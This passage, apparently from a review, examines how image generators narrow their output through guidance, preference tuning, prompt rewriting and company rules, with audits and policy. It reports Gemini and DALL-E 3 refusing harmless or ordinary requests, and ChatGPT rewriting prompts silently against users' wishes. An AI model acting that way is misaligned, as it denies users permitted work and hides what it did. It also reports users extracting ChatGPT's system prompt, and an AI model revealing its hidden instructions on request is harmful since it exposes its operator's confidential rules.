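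Guidance favours features that set a prompt apart from other prompts, even if those features are rare overall. In an invented example, half of the pictures captioned "a disabled person" show a wheelchair, compared with 1 per cent of all pictures of people. A picture with a wheelchair is then 99 times as likely to have that caption as one without. At *w* = 1 half of the output would show a wheelchair, and at *w* = 2 the formula gives 99 per cent. This could be one reason why "disabled" mostly produced wheelchairs in all 17 models that Lichtenberg and colleagues tested, and more generally why generators reduce groups to a few markers.

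Real sampling departs from the formula in several ways. The formula describes finished pictures, but guidance acts on noisy ones that could still become many scenes. The model can only estimate the average fit of those scenes, and raising an average to the fifth power is not the same as averaging the fifth powers. The model's estimates also contain errors, which a high *w* magnifies, often producing harsh colours and contrast. Drawing takes a limited number of steps, and each adds a small error. Developers also train some fast models to imitate guided pictures directly, which builds in the sharpening and may leave the user no setting to turn down.

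The 88 per cent figure therefore indicates the direction of the effect but is not a forecast. The effect is easy to measure in most downloadable models, because anyone can generate images from the same prompts and starting noise at several strengths and compare how varied they are.

### How tuning multiplies probabilities

Preference tuning changes the model itself. Let p(*x*) be the probability that the base model draws picture *x* for a given prompt, q(*x*) the probability after tuning, and r(*x*) the reward model's score. Developers want a high average score, but a model that chased the score without limit might end up drawing one high-scoring picture for ever. A common approach is therefore to maximise

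average of r(*x*) − β · KL(q, p)

where KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [q(*x*) / p(*x*)] over the tuned model's pictures. It measures how far tuning has moved the model, and β sets the price of moving.

Because r(*x*) equals β · log exp(r(*x*)/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β · average of log { q(*x*) / [p(*x*) · exp(r(*x*)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets gives each picture a weight. Dividing these weights by their total, *Z*, turns them into proper probabilities, q\*(*x*), and the whole quantity becomes

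β · log *Z* − β · KL(q, q\*)

The first part doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when q is the same as q\*. So the best possible tuned model is

q\*(*x*) = p(*x*) · exp(r(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Tuning thus multiplies each picture's probability by exp(score/β), apart from the common factor *Z*, so only differences between scores affect the relative odds. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88 to 12.

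The same arithmetic shows how tuning can override a request. Suppose a user asks for a blurred photograph, and the base model draws a blurred one 60 per cent of the time and a sharp one otherwise. If the reward model scores sharp pictures one point higher, the tuned model will draw a blurred one only 17 per cent of the time. A reward model that gave priority to matching the request would make blurred pictures more common instead.

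Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and some methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. The formula also implies that tuning never completely removes a picture or creates one that the base model could not draw. But a user who generates four pictures probably can't tell whether a scene is very rare or missing.

### Asking for what the score dislikes

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models give more weight to taste than to the request. They took 300 ordinary picture captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four features that guidelines for human raters describe as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or missing detail. Each image model then made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered version. A language model judged which picture fitted the altered prompt better, and Guo and colleagues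 counted a success when it chose the one made from that prompt.

| Model | Relation to its family | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | starting model | 56.0 |
| DanceFlux | tuned for taste | 36.3 |
| PrefFlux | tuned for taste | 59.7 |
| Flux Krea | tuned for one team's taste, from a rawer version | 78.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | starting model | 71.7 |
| Playground | tuned for taste | 58.0 |
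| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | starting model | 70.7 |
| The same, tuned with PickScore | tuned for taste | 68.7 |
| The same, tuned with GenEval | tuned to follow instructions | 72.3 |
| Nano Banana | separate product | 99.0 |

DanceFlux and Playground did much worse than the models they were compared with. The small drop after tuning with PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices, could easily be chance, and PrefFlux did slightly better than its starting model. On a second measure of fit, from an image-and-text matching model called BLIP, DanceFlux also scored well below FLUX.1 dev, but Playground scored almost the same as Stable Diffusion XL. The results suggest that some tuning for taste makes a model worse at unusual requests, but they don't show that all such tuning does.

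DanceFlux also made unusual pictures more conventional. Guo and colleagues had it redraw successful pictures by Nano Banana, giving it the altered prompts as well. Its versions scored 3.13 points higher than the originals for conventional beauty on the reward model HPSv3, and Flux Krea's scored 2.18 points higher.

Guo and colleagues then had the reward models score both pictures against the altered prompt. HPSv3 scored the requested picture higher only 38.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, two models without this kind of tuning, did so 91.3 and 96.5 per cent of the time, so the prompts were not too hard to interpret. By the formula above, tuning with HPSv3 would push a model away from most of these requests. But PickScore scored the requested picture higher 85.1 per cent of the time, which may be why tuning with it did so little harm.

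Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using emotions. They generated happy faces and then edited each one to look angry, frightened or sad, aiming to change nothing else. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching face the higher score in 19 per cent of cases for anger, 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. The figures for BLIP were 96, 79 and 95 per cent. The generators showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger and FLUX.1 dev scored 0.51, but DanceFlux scored higher for happiness.

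The bias also appeared with real photographs and paintings. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs that were deliberately blurred, badly exposed or otherwise unconventional, and used another model to generate a clean picture of the same content. Even when the prompt described the unconventional style, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. HPSv3 gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, which would have placed tenth among 12 entries on its ranking of image models. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

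The result for photographs is stronger than the one for paintings. The ranking of image models used different prompts, so comparing the paintings with it was not a fair comparison, and HPSv3 was not designed to judge art history. For the photographs, the prompt named the style, and the picture without that style still scored higher.

The strict selection of HPSv3's raters and ratings probably contributed to the bias, but Guo and colleagues did not test this by training another reward model on the discarded ratings.

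### Attractive faces

Facial beauty may be the most important part of taste in pictures of people. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that every face was generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked each set by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they rated how attractive each face was.

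Mannering and colleagues first compared only the real photographs, where differences in technical quality should be small. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher even when asked about quality, and this tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

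Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models had picked up the same bias. They took 100 photographs of faces and changed one feature at a time, such as hair colour or nose shape, to make 16,000 pictures, all captioned "a photo of a face". The table shows their results alongside those of Guo and colleagues.

| Reward model | Chose the requested unusual picture (per cent) | Correlation of score with attractiveness |
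|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 0.52 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 | 0.68 |
| MPS | 70.6 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 0.30 |
| PickScore | 85.1 | 0.64 |

Attractiveness had the strongest link to the score of all 40 features tested, for every model except ImageReward. PickScore usually rewards an unusual style when the caption specifies one, but it strongly favours attractive faces when the caption is unspecific. A reward model can therefore narrow a generator's defaults without stopping it from following users' specific requests.

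Fatness lowered the score in three of the five models, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.58. Scores like these could help explain why the products Wiegand and colleagues tested drew almost no overweight patients, but the finished pictures don't show which scores, if any, the companies used.

Editing one feature can alter others by accident, so Mannering and colleagues also ran HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs. Its scores still correlated with people's judgements of beauty, but more weakly, at 0.35 in both sets. Scores from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which they included as a control, had no clear link to attractiveness. They rose with earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with moustaches, which agrees with Taylor and colleagues' finding that the predictor favours pictures of women.

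Mannering and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face model with PickScore. Both then generated faces that were younger, more often female and, according to software trained on human ratings, more attractive. The small model also turned many faces that had not looked white into white ones. Of the evidence on faces, this comes closest to isolating the effect of preference tuning, because it compares each model with itself before tuning. It supports the young Jyväskylä artist's fear that generated people resemble each other, at least for these two rather old models.

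The last test left the model unchanged and adjusted its starting noise, step by step, to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of faces generated by PixArt-α, a downloadable model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score went up even though the pictures matched the prompt less closely. Products don't necessarily optimize for a score this heavily, but ten of the 18 models on a popular ranking of open image models in August 2026 had been through some form of preference tuning.

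Giving raters better instructions might reduce the bias in the training data. The people whose choices trained ImageReward had to judge fit with the prompt, technical quality and harmlessness, not personal taste, and ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness. That matches the difference between the two sets of instructions given to the 47 participants. Developers can also correct a finished score by subtracting the part that attractiveness predicts. For pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. Mannering and colleagues did not tune a model with the corrected score, so it is not known whether its faces would be more varied.

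### Models that follow unusual requests

Some image models follow unconventional requests well, which suggests that narrowing is not inherent in the technology. Nano Banana followed 99 per cent of Guo and colleagues' unconventional requests, and it scored 0.84 for angry faces and 0.80 for frightened ones, far above DanceFlux. Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 Medium, without the extra tuning for taste, followed about seven requests in ten. Flux Krea did better than both, even though its developers had tuned it for taste. According to Guo and colleagues, its developers started from a rawer model and tuned it lightly, or towards a less general taste.

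An image generator can follow requests well and still have narrow defaults. Nano Banana (Google's name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) is one of the three models with low breadth in the audit of human values. It can draw a murky, badly lit scene when a prompt describes one, but draws much the same few scenes when a prompt says only "a successful person".

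## Rewritten prompts, refusals and company rules in public products

Most of the experiments so far used models that anyone can download. Public products also rewrite prompts and refuse some requests, under rules that company staff write. If anyone has deliberately built values into image generators, the best evidence should be in those rules.

### What the rewriter adds

For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts, which audits of finished pictures leave out. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts for everyday things, such as "a living room" or "a family", spread evenly over 14 subjects that include housing, religion, politics and policing. The researchers submitted each prompt once in English with no country named, and again in translation for each of 31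 pairings of a language and a place, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. A native speaker checked the translations. The pairings cover 15 languages, and some places appear more than once, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. The benchmark has 8,960 prompts in total.

The audit covered DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026. All three return the rewritten prompt to developers, but users of the ordinary web versions don't see it. xAI also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 its developer tools began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt, so the audit couldn't include it.

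The rewritten prompts are long and specific. Imagen turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, he in a linen shirt and she in a white sundress. The new prompt excluded couples of two women and couples at a kitchen table before any image was generated. DALL-E 3 placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. An Egyptian doing sports became a runner beside the Nile, with the pyramids in the background.

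To compare places, Urman and colleagues calculated a Contextual Markedness Score:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(*p*), e(*p*, *c*))

Here e(*p*) is the list of numbers that a text-comparison model assigns to the rewritten version of prompt *p* with no place named, and e(*p*, *c*) is the list for the version that names place *c*. The score is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and rises as the texts have less in common. Averaging over the prompts gives one score for each pairing and system. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a party in Morocco should differ from the default party, so the researchers looked for inequality between places.

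The United States scored lowest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain at 0.24 to 0.35 and then Germany. Finland, with Finnish prompts, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The order was moderately similar across the systems, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.67. Seo and colleagues found that default pictures resemble American ones, and this audit finds a similar resemblance in the text before the image model runs.

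The United States' position is more trustworthy than the rest of the ranking. The default prompts were in English, while prompts for most other places were in another language. DALL-E 3 and Imagen rewrote every prompt in English, but GPT-Image returned 52.6 per cent of its rewrites in other languages, and the researchers machine-translated these into English, which can itself add differences. Language could explain part of Finland's result, but not the American one, because Britain, Australia and India also had English prompts and still scored higher. The place name may also add to the distance, since Urman and colleagues describe removing place names only for their second score.

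### Snow in Finland, chalets in Switzerland

A rewriter can change a country's prompts heavily and still respect its variety, provided that it adds different things to different subjects. The Cultural Flattening Score tests for this. The researchers listed the words that each rewriter had inserted, dropped place names, and gave each word a high weight if the rewriter inserted it often for one place and rarely for others. Words above the 75th percentile of these weights within a system count as distinctive. The score combines two shares:

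prevalence = distinctive inserted words / all different inserted words

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter inserts 1,000 different words for a country and 200 are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.2. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.9 and the flattening score is 0.55. GPT-Image had that score for Finland with Swedish prompts, one of the highest in the audit.

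Swiss and Nordic places scored highest for flattening, although complaints about Western bias would suggest that the worst cases lie outside the West. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system and in all three of its languages. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. For the most flattened places, only 15 to 22 per cent of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts. Snow, pines and birches were added to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics, and alps, chalets and fondue were added to prompts about Switzerland.

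Two features of the score help to explain this ranking. First, rewriters can add snow and lakes behind almost anyone, but can add a sombrero only where someone can wear it. Stereotypes made of scenery therefore spread to more prompts than those made of objects, though they may offend less. The rewriters gave Egypt pyramids and sphinxes, Mexico mariachi bands and cactuses, and Saudi Arabia deserts and long robes. Mexicans might well find their stereotypes more offensive than Finns find snow and lakes. Second, Urman and colleagues chose the stereotypes by reading the word lists and did not ask people from the 31 contexts to judge them.

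The other feature is the use of an ordinary average to combine prevalence and spread. This average doesn't penalise a place that is high on only one of them, although the paper says it does and that flattening requires both. For example, a place with shares of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.55, while a place with 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.50. A geometric mean, the square root of the two shares' product, would reverse their order, with scores of 0.42 and 0.49. Switzerland and Finland might no longer lead under that formula, but the same few words would still have turned up in nearly all their prompts.

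### The same prompt with and without a rewrite

None of this shows that the rewriting changes the pictures, since an image model might add a koala to a picture of Australia without being told to. In the three products, the markedness of the text and that of the images were loosely correlated, at 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image and 0.50 for Imagen. On average, 33 to 46 per cent of the 20 words that best distinguished the pictures of a place were also among the 20 that best distinguished its rewritten prompts.

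Urman and colleagues therefore ran an ablation. They gave the English prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and GPT-Image's rewrites of them, to two image models that have no rewriting stage, FLUX.2 dev and SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL), keeping all settings the same. A vision-language model then described each picture. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained each word.

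| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| Britain, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

Because only the prompt changed, the rewriting caused these increases. Rain appeared in none of FLUX.2's British pictures before rewriting and in 8.8 per cent afterwards, while suburbs rose from 1.8 to 12.9 per cent of its American pictures. India was a partial exception, since the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the plain prompts, and the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Rewriting also removed details such as unpaved ground, which appeared in 6.7 per cent of SDXL's Indian pictures from the original prompts and in none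 from the rewritten ones.

The two scores are less helpful here than the simple counts. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries with FLUX.2 and for all but India with SDXL. But the typical rise with FLUX.2 was largest for the United States, so some of that rise probably reflects added detail of any kind. Average flattening scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. But several individual scores exceed 1, including 1.29 for Britain, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The calculation must differ from the published formula, so it is safer to leave these figures aside.

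A smaller test extended the ablation to Switzerland, comparing German, French and Italian prompts with English prompts, both original and rewritten. Rewriting added lederhosen and fondue, but changing the language did not. The causal result covers only four English-speaking contexts, one Swiss case and one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a language model that the researchers chose themselves, partly to save money. OpenAI's own apps may use a different rewriter, and the image models in the ablation weren't the ones in the products. The experiment shows that a rewriter can put stereotypes into pictures, but not how much of any product's stereotyping comes from rewriting.

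WORLDVIEW also covers only one country in sub-Saharan Africa (Cameroon), one in Latin America (Mexico), and none in South-East Asia or Central Asia. All three systems come from OpenAI or Google.

### Which prompts the products refuse

An audit of finished pictures can't cover the prompts that a product refused. Urman and colleagues tried each refused prompt at least five times before recording it as blocked. Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt, while GPT-Image produced nothing for 105 of the 8,960 prompts and DALL-E 3 produced nothing for 152.

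Almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals were of political prompts, and the rate varied widely by context. It refused 72 per cent of political prompts for mainland China, 66 per cent for Taiwan, 52 per cent for Ukraine when prompted in Ukrainian and 50 per cent for Russia, but under 17 per cent for each English-speaking context. Each context had only 20 political prompts, so a different set could easily change the exact percentages, but the gap between China and the English-speaking contexts is too wide to be explained by the wording of a few prompts.

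A filter that treats international conflict as sensitive could explain the results for all four places, and so could one that flags ordinary political words in some languages as dangerous. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Authoritarian government can't be the common factor, because Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies. Whatever the cause, somebody illustrating a lesson on Taiwanese politics got much less from DALL-E 3 than somebody illustrating one on British politics.

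The paper is inconsistent about GPT-Image. The main text states that both GPT-Image and DALL-E 3 block political prompts more often for non-Western or authoritarian places. The appendix reports fewer refusals for GPT-Image, spread over policing, immigration and politics, with no major skew. Because the appendix is more detailed, the unequal treatment of politics is well supported only for DALL-E 3, the older system.

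### OpenAI's instructions about people and artists

OpenAI has adjusted which people its image generators show since 2022, when it announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without stating race or gender. The aim was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately. In the company's internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't give the starting figure, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 5 to 60 per cent, or only from 1 to 12 per cent.

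The DALL-E 3 system card, which OpenAI published in October 2023, describes both the problem and the company's choice more openly. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to specify more varied people, and wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to do so when a prompt doesn't specify who is in a group. It also conceded that the resulting mix may match no particular culture or place. The standard for that mix had changed since the 2022 announcement, from the world's population to something closer to an ideal.

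The card reports mistakes, including a request for tiny potato kings with crowns and thrones that was rewritten to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens. It also reports that a prompt about two people holding signs that said "we the people" could bypass the diversity instruction, producing four very similar pictures.

OpenAI tested stronger versions, scoring each set-up on how closely it matched the behaviour the company wanted. The scores are only useful for comparing the set-ups with each other. Untuned instructions scored 60.8, tuned instructions 64.0, and tuned instructions followed by a second rewriting model 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The stereotypes that survived in DALL-E 3 therefore resulted partly from a trade-off the company knew about,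 though this doesn't mean it wanted them.

The card reports two other defaults but describes no specific remedy for either. DALL-E 3 drew people who matched conventional ideals of beauty, and it often drew blind people with eye coverings and deaf people with ear coverings. The instructions on race and gender would not have helped, because they could vary a person's descent and still leave the same slim figure.

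Soon after launch, users found that ChatGPT would print its instructions for DALL-E 3 when asked. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the text. OpenAI hadn't confirmed it, but different accounts received identical wording, so ChatGPT probably didn't invent it. Under these rules, ChatGPT should state descent and gender for "EACH person" when it rewrites a prompt, and people in one occupation should not all share a gender or race. The rules also set a default style: at least one or two of every four pictures should be photographs unless the request suggests otherwise.

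More than a year later, the WORLDVIEW audit recorded a rewritten prompt that shows what such a rule can do. DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into an East Asian mother and a white father, picnicking with a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Very few families are like this. If every request produced a similar mix, a rule meant to add variety would repeat one unusual kind of family instead of showing different kinds across pictures. The audit prints only this example, so it doesn't establish how often this happened.

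The system card describes a refusal that applies to the styles of living artists, and presents it as a response to concerns in the creative community rather than a matter of taste. The text in The Decoder covers anyone whose last work is less than 100 years old, including Picasso and Frida Kahlo. The rewriter should replace the artist's name with three adjectives, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium. Van Gogh and Klimt are old enough to name directly. Replacing names may still narrow the range of styles, because three adjectives can't describe everything that separates Kahlo from other painters of her time. It could equally lead users to describe what they want instead of relying on a few famous names. Neither source measures the effect on the pictures.

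### Google's pause in February 2024

Google launched a feature for generating pictures of people in its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it three weeks later. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" after the app misrepresented the race of historical figures. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often downplayed or left out white people.

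The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as particular historical settings. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and began refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted it to refuse to make pictures of any group.

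Google's statement is strong evidence that it deliberately varied the people in its pictures, because it had nothing to gain from inventing that during a scandal about it. Its denial that it meant to rewrite history is weaker evidence, because any company would say so. The denial is still plausible, since a rule that adds variety to pictures of footballers will also add it to pictures of Vikings unless somebody writes an exception.

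The episode gives little evidence of how common such pictures were. Raghavan wrote that "some" were inaccurate or offensive and gave no count. People share pictures online because they are absurd, so the famous examples could have come from a product that failed on half of its historical prompts or on one in a thousand. WORLDVIEW, by contrast, has systematic counts, but they give no evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Google told the systems to add snow to pictures of Finland. Similar clichés appeared in both companies' systems, and Urman and colleagues suspect that shared data and training practices are the cause.

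### Too little diversity or too much

Some critics of these products say that companies leave stereotypes in place, and others say that they impose diversity nobody asked for. The evidence supports both complaints, although public argument usually treats them as opposed. In OpenAI's own trial, the images showed mostly young white women before the company intervened, and OpenAI concedes in its card that bias remained afterwards. The potato kingdom, the Gemini pictures and the patients discussed earlier, who included men with a complication of pregnancy, show variety where it made no sense.

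A single product can have both faults because its rules single out a few traits. Race and gender are easy to name in a sentence and to check in a test. Age, weight, wealth and setting receive less effort, so a picture can show an unlikely mixture of ancestries in a predictable park. Removing the diversity rules would not make the pictures neutral. Without them, DALL-E 3 leaned towards one kind of woman by default, and nothing suggests that most users had asked for that.

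The second complaint is strongest when the prompt already implies the person's ancestry. If a user names a medieval king, changing the king's ancestry overrides the request. A prompt for "a firefighter" leaves ancestry open, so the company has to choose some distribution of firefighters. Critics can still object to the distribution it chose, or to the fact that it chose in secret. Under the leaked rules, ChatGPT was supposed to replace references to real people "silently", even when a user asked it not to change the prompt. Letting users read rewrites and switch them off would address much of both complaints, because users who dislike the koala or the assigned ancestry could delete it.

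### Fewer refusals after 2025

OpenAI loosened its rules when it put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025. Its head of model behaviour explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post in the personal newsletter Reservoir Samples. The company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm, on the principle that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures could opt out of being drawn. The generator could now draw swastikas in educational or cultural settings, but the rules for minors stayed strict.

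Earlier versions refused requests to make a person's eyes "look more Asian" or to make a person "heavier", and the newsletter concedes that this implied there was something offensive about those features. The refusals were presumably meant to prevent mockery, but they also blocked ordinary requests for appearances that the defaults left out, so users could not get around a narrow default by asking. The newsletter gives no refusal rates from before or after the change, so it documents the new policy but not its results.

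The rules in force in late 2026 reveal less about representation than the 2023 card did. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI reports how well its filters caught forbidden pictures when tested with prompts written to break the rules. In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 pictures violated policy, and the filters caught 96.1 per cent of those. In the "thinking" mode, only 6.7 per cent of the pictures violated policy, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, 87.5 per cent. With filtering, about 99 per cent of the results were safe in both modes.

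The card has no figures on the sex, age or ancestry of the people drawn. It also doesn't report how often the filters stop a harmless request, a fault Google admitted to in 2024. A test made up of deliberately difficult prompts can't measure that rate. This gap matters more as use grows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put weekly output at more than 3 billion pictures in September 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put it at 4 billion by 4 November. At that volume, if the filters wrongly stopped one request for every thousand pictures made, they would stop 4 million harmless requests a week.

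### Government rules in the United States and China

In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), used the behavior of image generators to argue for government action. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for images, and another that would not draw pictures celebrating white people's achievements. The order names no products, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traces the examples to Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

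The order says the pictures came out wrong because the developer had trained the model to put diversity before accuracy. Google says it wanted diversity in some pictures and failed to exclude others. Both describe a deliberate measure, but only the order treats the historical errors as something the developer was willing to accept for the sake of diversity, and it cites no evidence for this.

The order's leading examples are pictures, but it applies only to federal purchases of large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce text. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful when users want facts and neutral, which means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet the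 neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model, so a published instruction to vary how firefighters are shown would seem more likely to comply than a hidden one.

The order's choice of example is a judgment about values. The order names one ideology and counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as part of it, but doesn't mention models that draw nearly everyone white. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget office five months later, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

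Vought also says that agencies buying image generators should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to demand. For sensitive uses of language models, agencies can ask about system instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy another country's government. Outside researchers usually lack this information, though what is disclosed to a purchasing office may not become public. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

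By late 2026, federal buyers were applying the order unevenly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, introduced a new contract clause on 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments after commenters objected. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to give accurate and objective answers. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists the products covered, including chatbots and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. Pure image models are not on the list, but a chatbot that also generates images could fall under the clause.

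By contrast, the Pentagon issued a memo a day later, on 20 October, that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies standard wording for contracts, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Testing pictures for "unsolicited ideological content" would be difficult because image generators always fill in details that the prompt leaves out. A user who asks for "a family" has requested neither a racially mixed family nor an all-white one. An inspector would need a reference set, such as the American census, to say which picture departs from neutrality, and the reported wording of the clause doesn't specify one.

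China regulates this area far more broadly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover images as well as text and apply to services offered to the public, not only to those the state buys. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits when they choose training data and design their models. American federal policy treats some of these anti-discrimination measures as a possible ideological distortion.

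In China, "enforcing values" can have its ordinary meaning of backing a rule with a penalty, because regulators can order a provider to correct or suspend its service. The American order also carries a penalty, but only for companies that sell to the government, which can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Neither text shows how the rules affected the pictures. Testing that would require running the same prompts through the same product before and after a rule changed, or through the versions that one company sells in two countries.

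## Interviews and workshops with the people depicted

To show a group fairly, a developer has to know what a fair picture of its members looks like, and outsiders often don't. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, asked a founder of a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature to rate generated pictures. One showed a person using a stepping stool at a school blackboard. The founder rated it as bad because the person looked like a child in uniform and the stool lacked the second step that keeps its user from falling. Somebody checking the picture against the prompt would probably have accepted it because it included a stool.

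Standard automatic scores don't reflect this knowledge either. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compares them with ratings from that organisation and two others, one for Kenyans with visual impairments and one for Americans with dwarfism. A representative of each organisation rated 90 to 120 pictures on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they showed the community as it wished to appear. The table gives the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between the automatic scores and these ratings.

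| Score | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (fit with the prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general taste) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (a language model judges fit) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Model trained on that community's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first two scores barely matched the ratings. The trained models did better, although their advantage over LLaVAScore could be due to chance. Each community's ratings came from a single person. When the representative of the visually impaired Kenyans rated some pictures twice, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so no automatic score could have matched them closely.

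### Ratings from eight countries

For *Back to the Communities*, researchers at three British universities first planned to build a benchmark from a checklist of cultural elements such as clothes, food and festivals. In March and April 2025 they discussed a draft with 34 people from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Myanmar, 29 of whom described themselves as experts in a relevant subject. The participants added many items, such as posture, tribal marks and ways of greeting. But the researchers gave up the benchmark after those who knew cultural studies warned against a universal test and others found pictures "kind of off" without being able to say why.

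One research team had small groups judge pictures of their own countries. Each group consisted of a member of the team and, in most cases, two other people from the same culture. The team ran 13 English prompts, such as "Generate an image of a person in [your country]", three times for each of eight countries in Google's Gemini app, which gave 312 pictures. Before judging them, each evaluator wrote down what the pictures should and should not contain. The evaluators scored every picture for realism, coherence, stereotypes, demeaning content and their own feelings about it, then met to discuss the results. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people comment individually on pictures before a workshop so that researchers can study individual views as well as shared ones.

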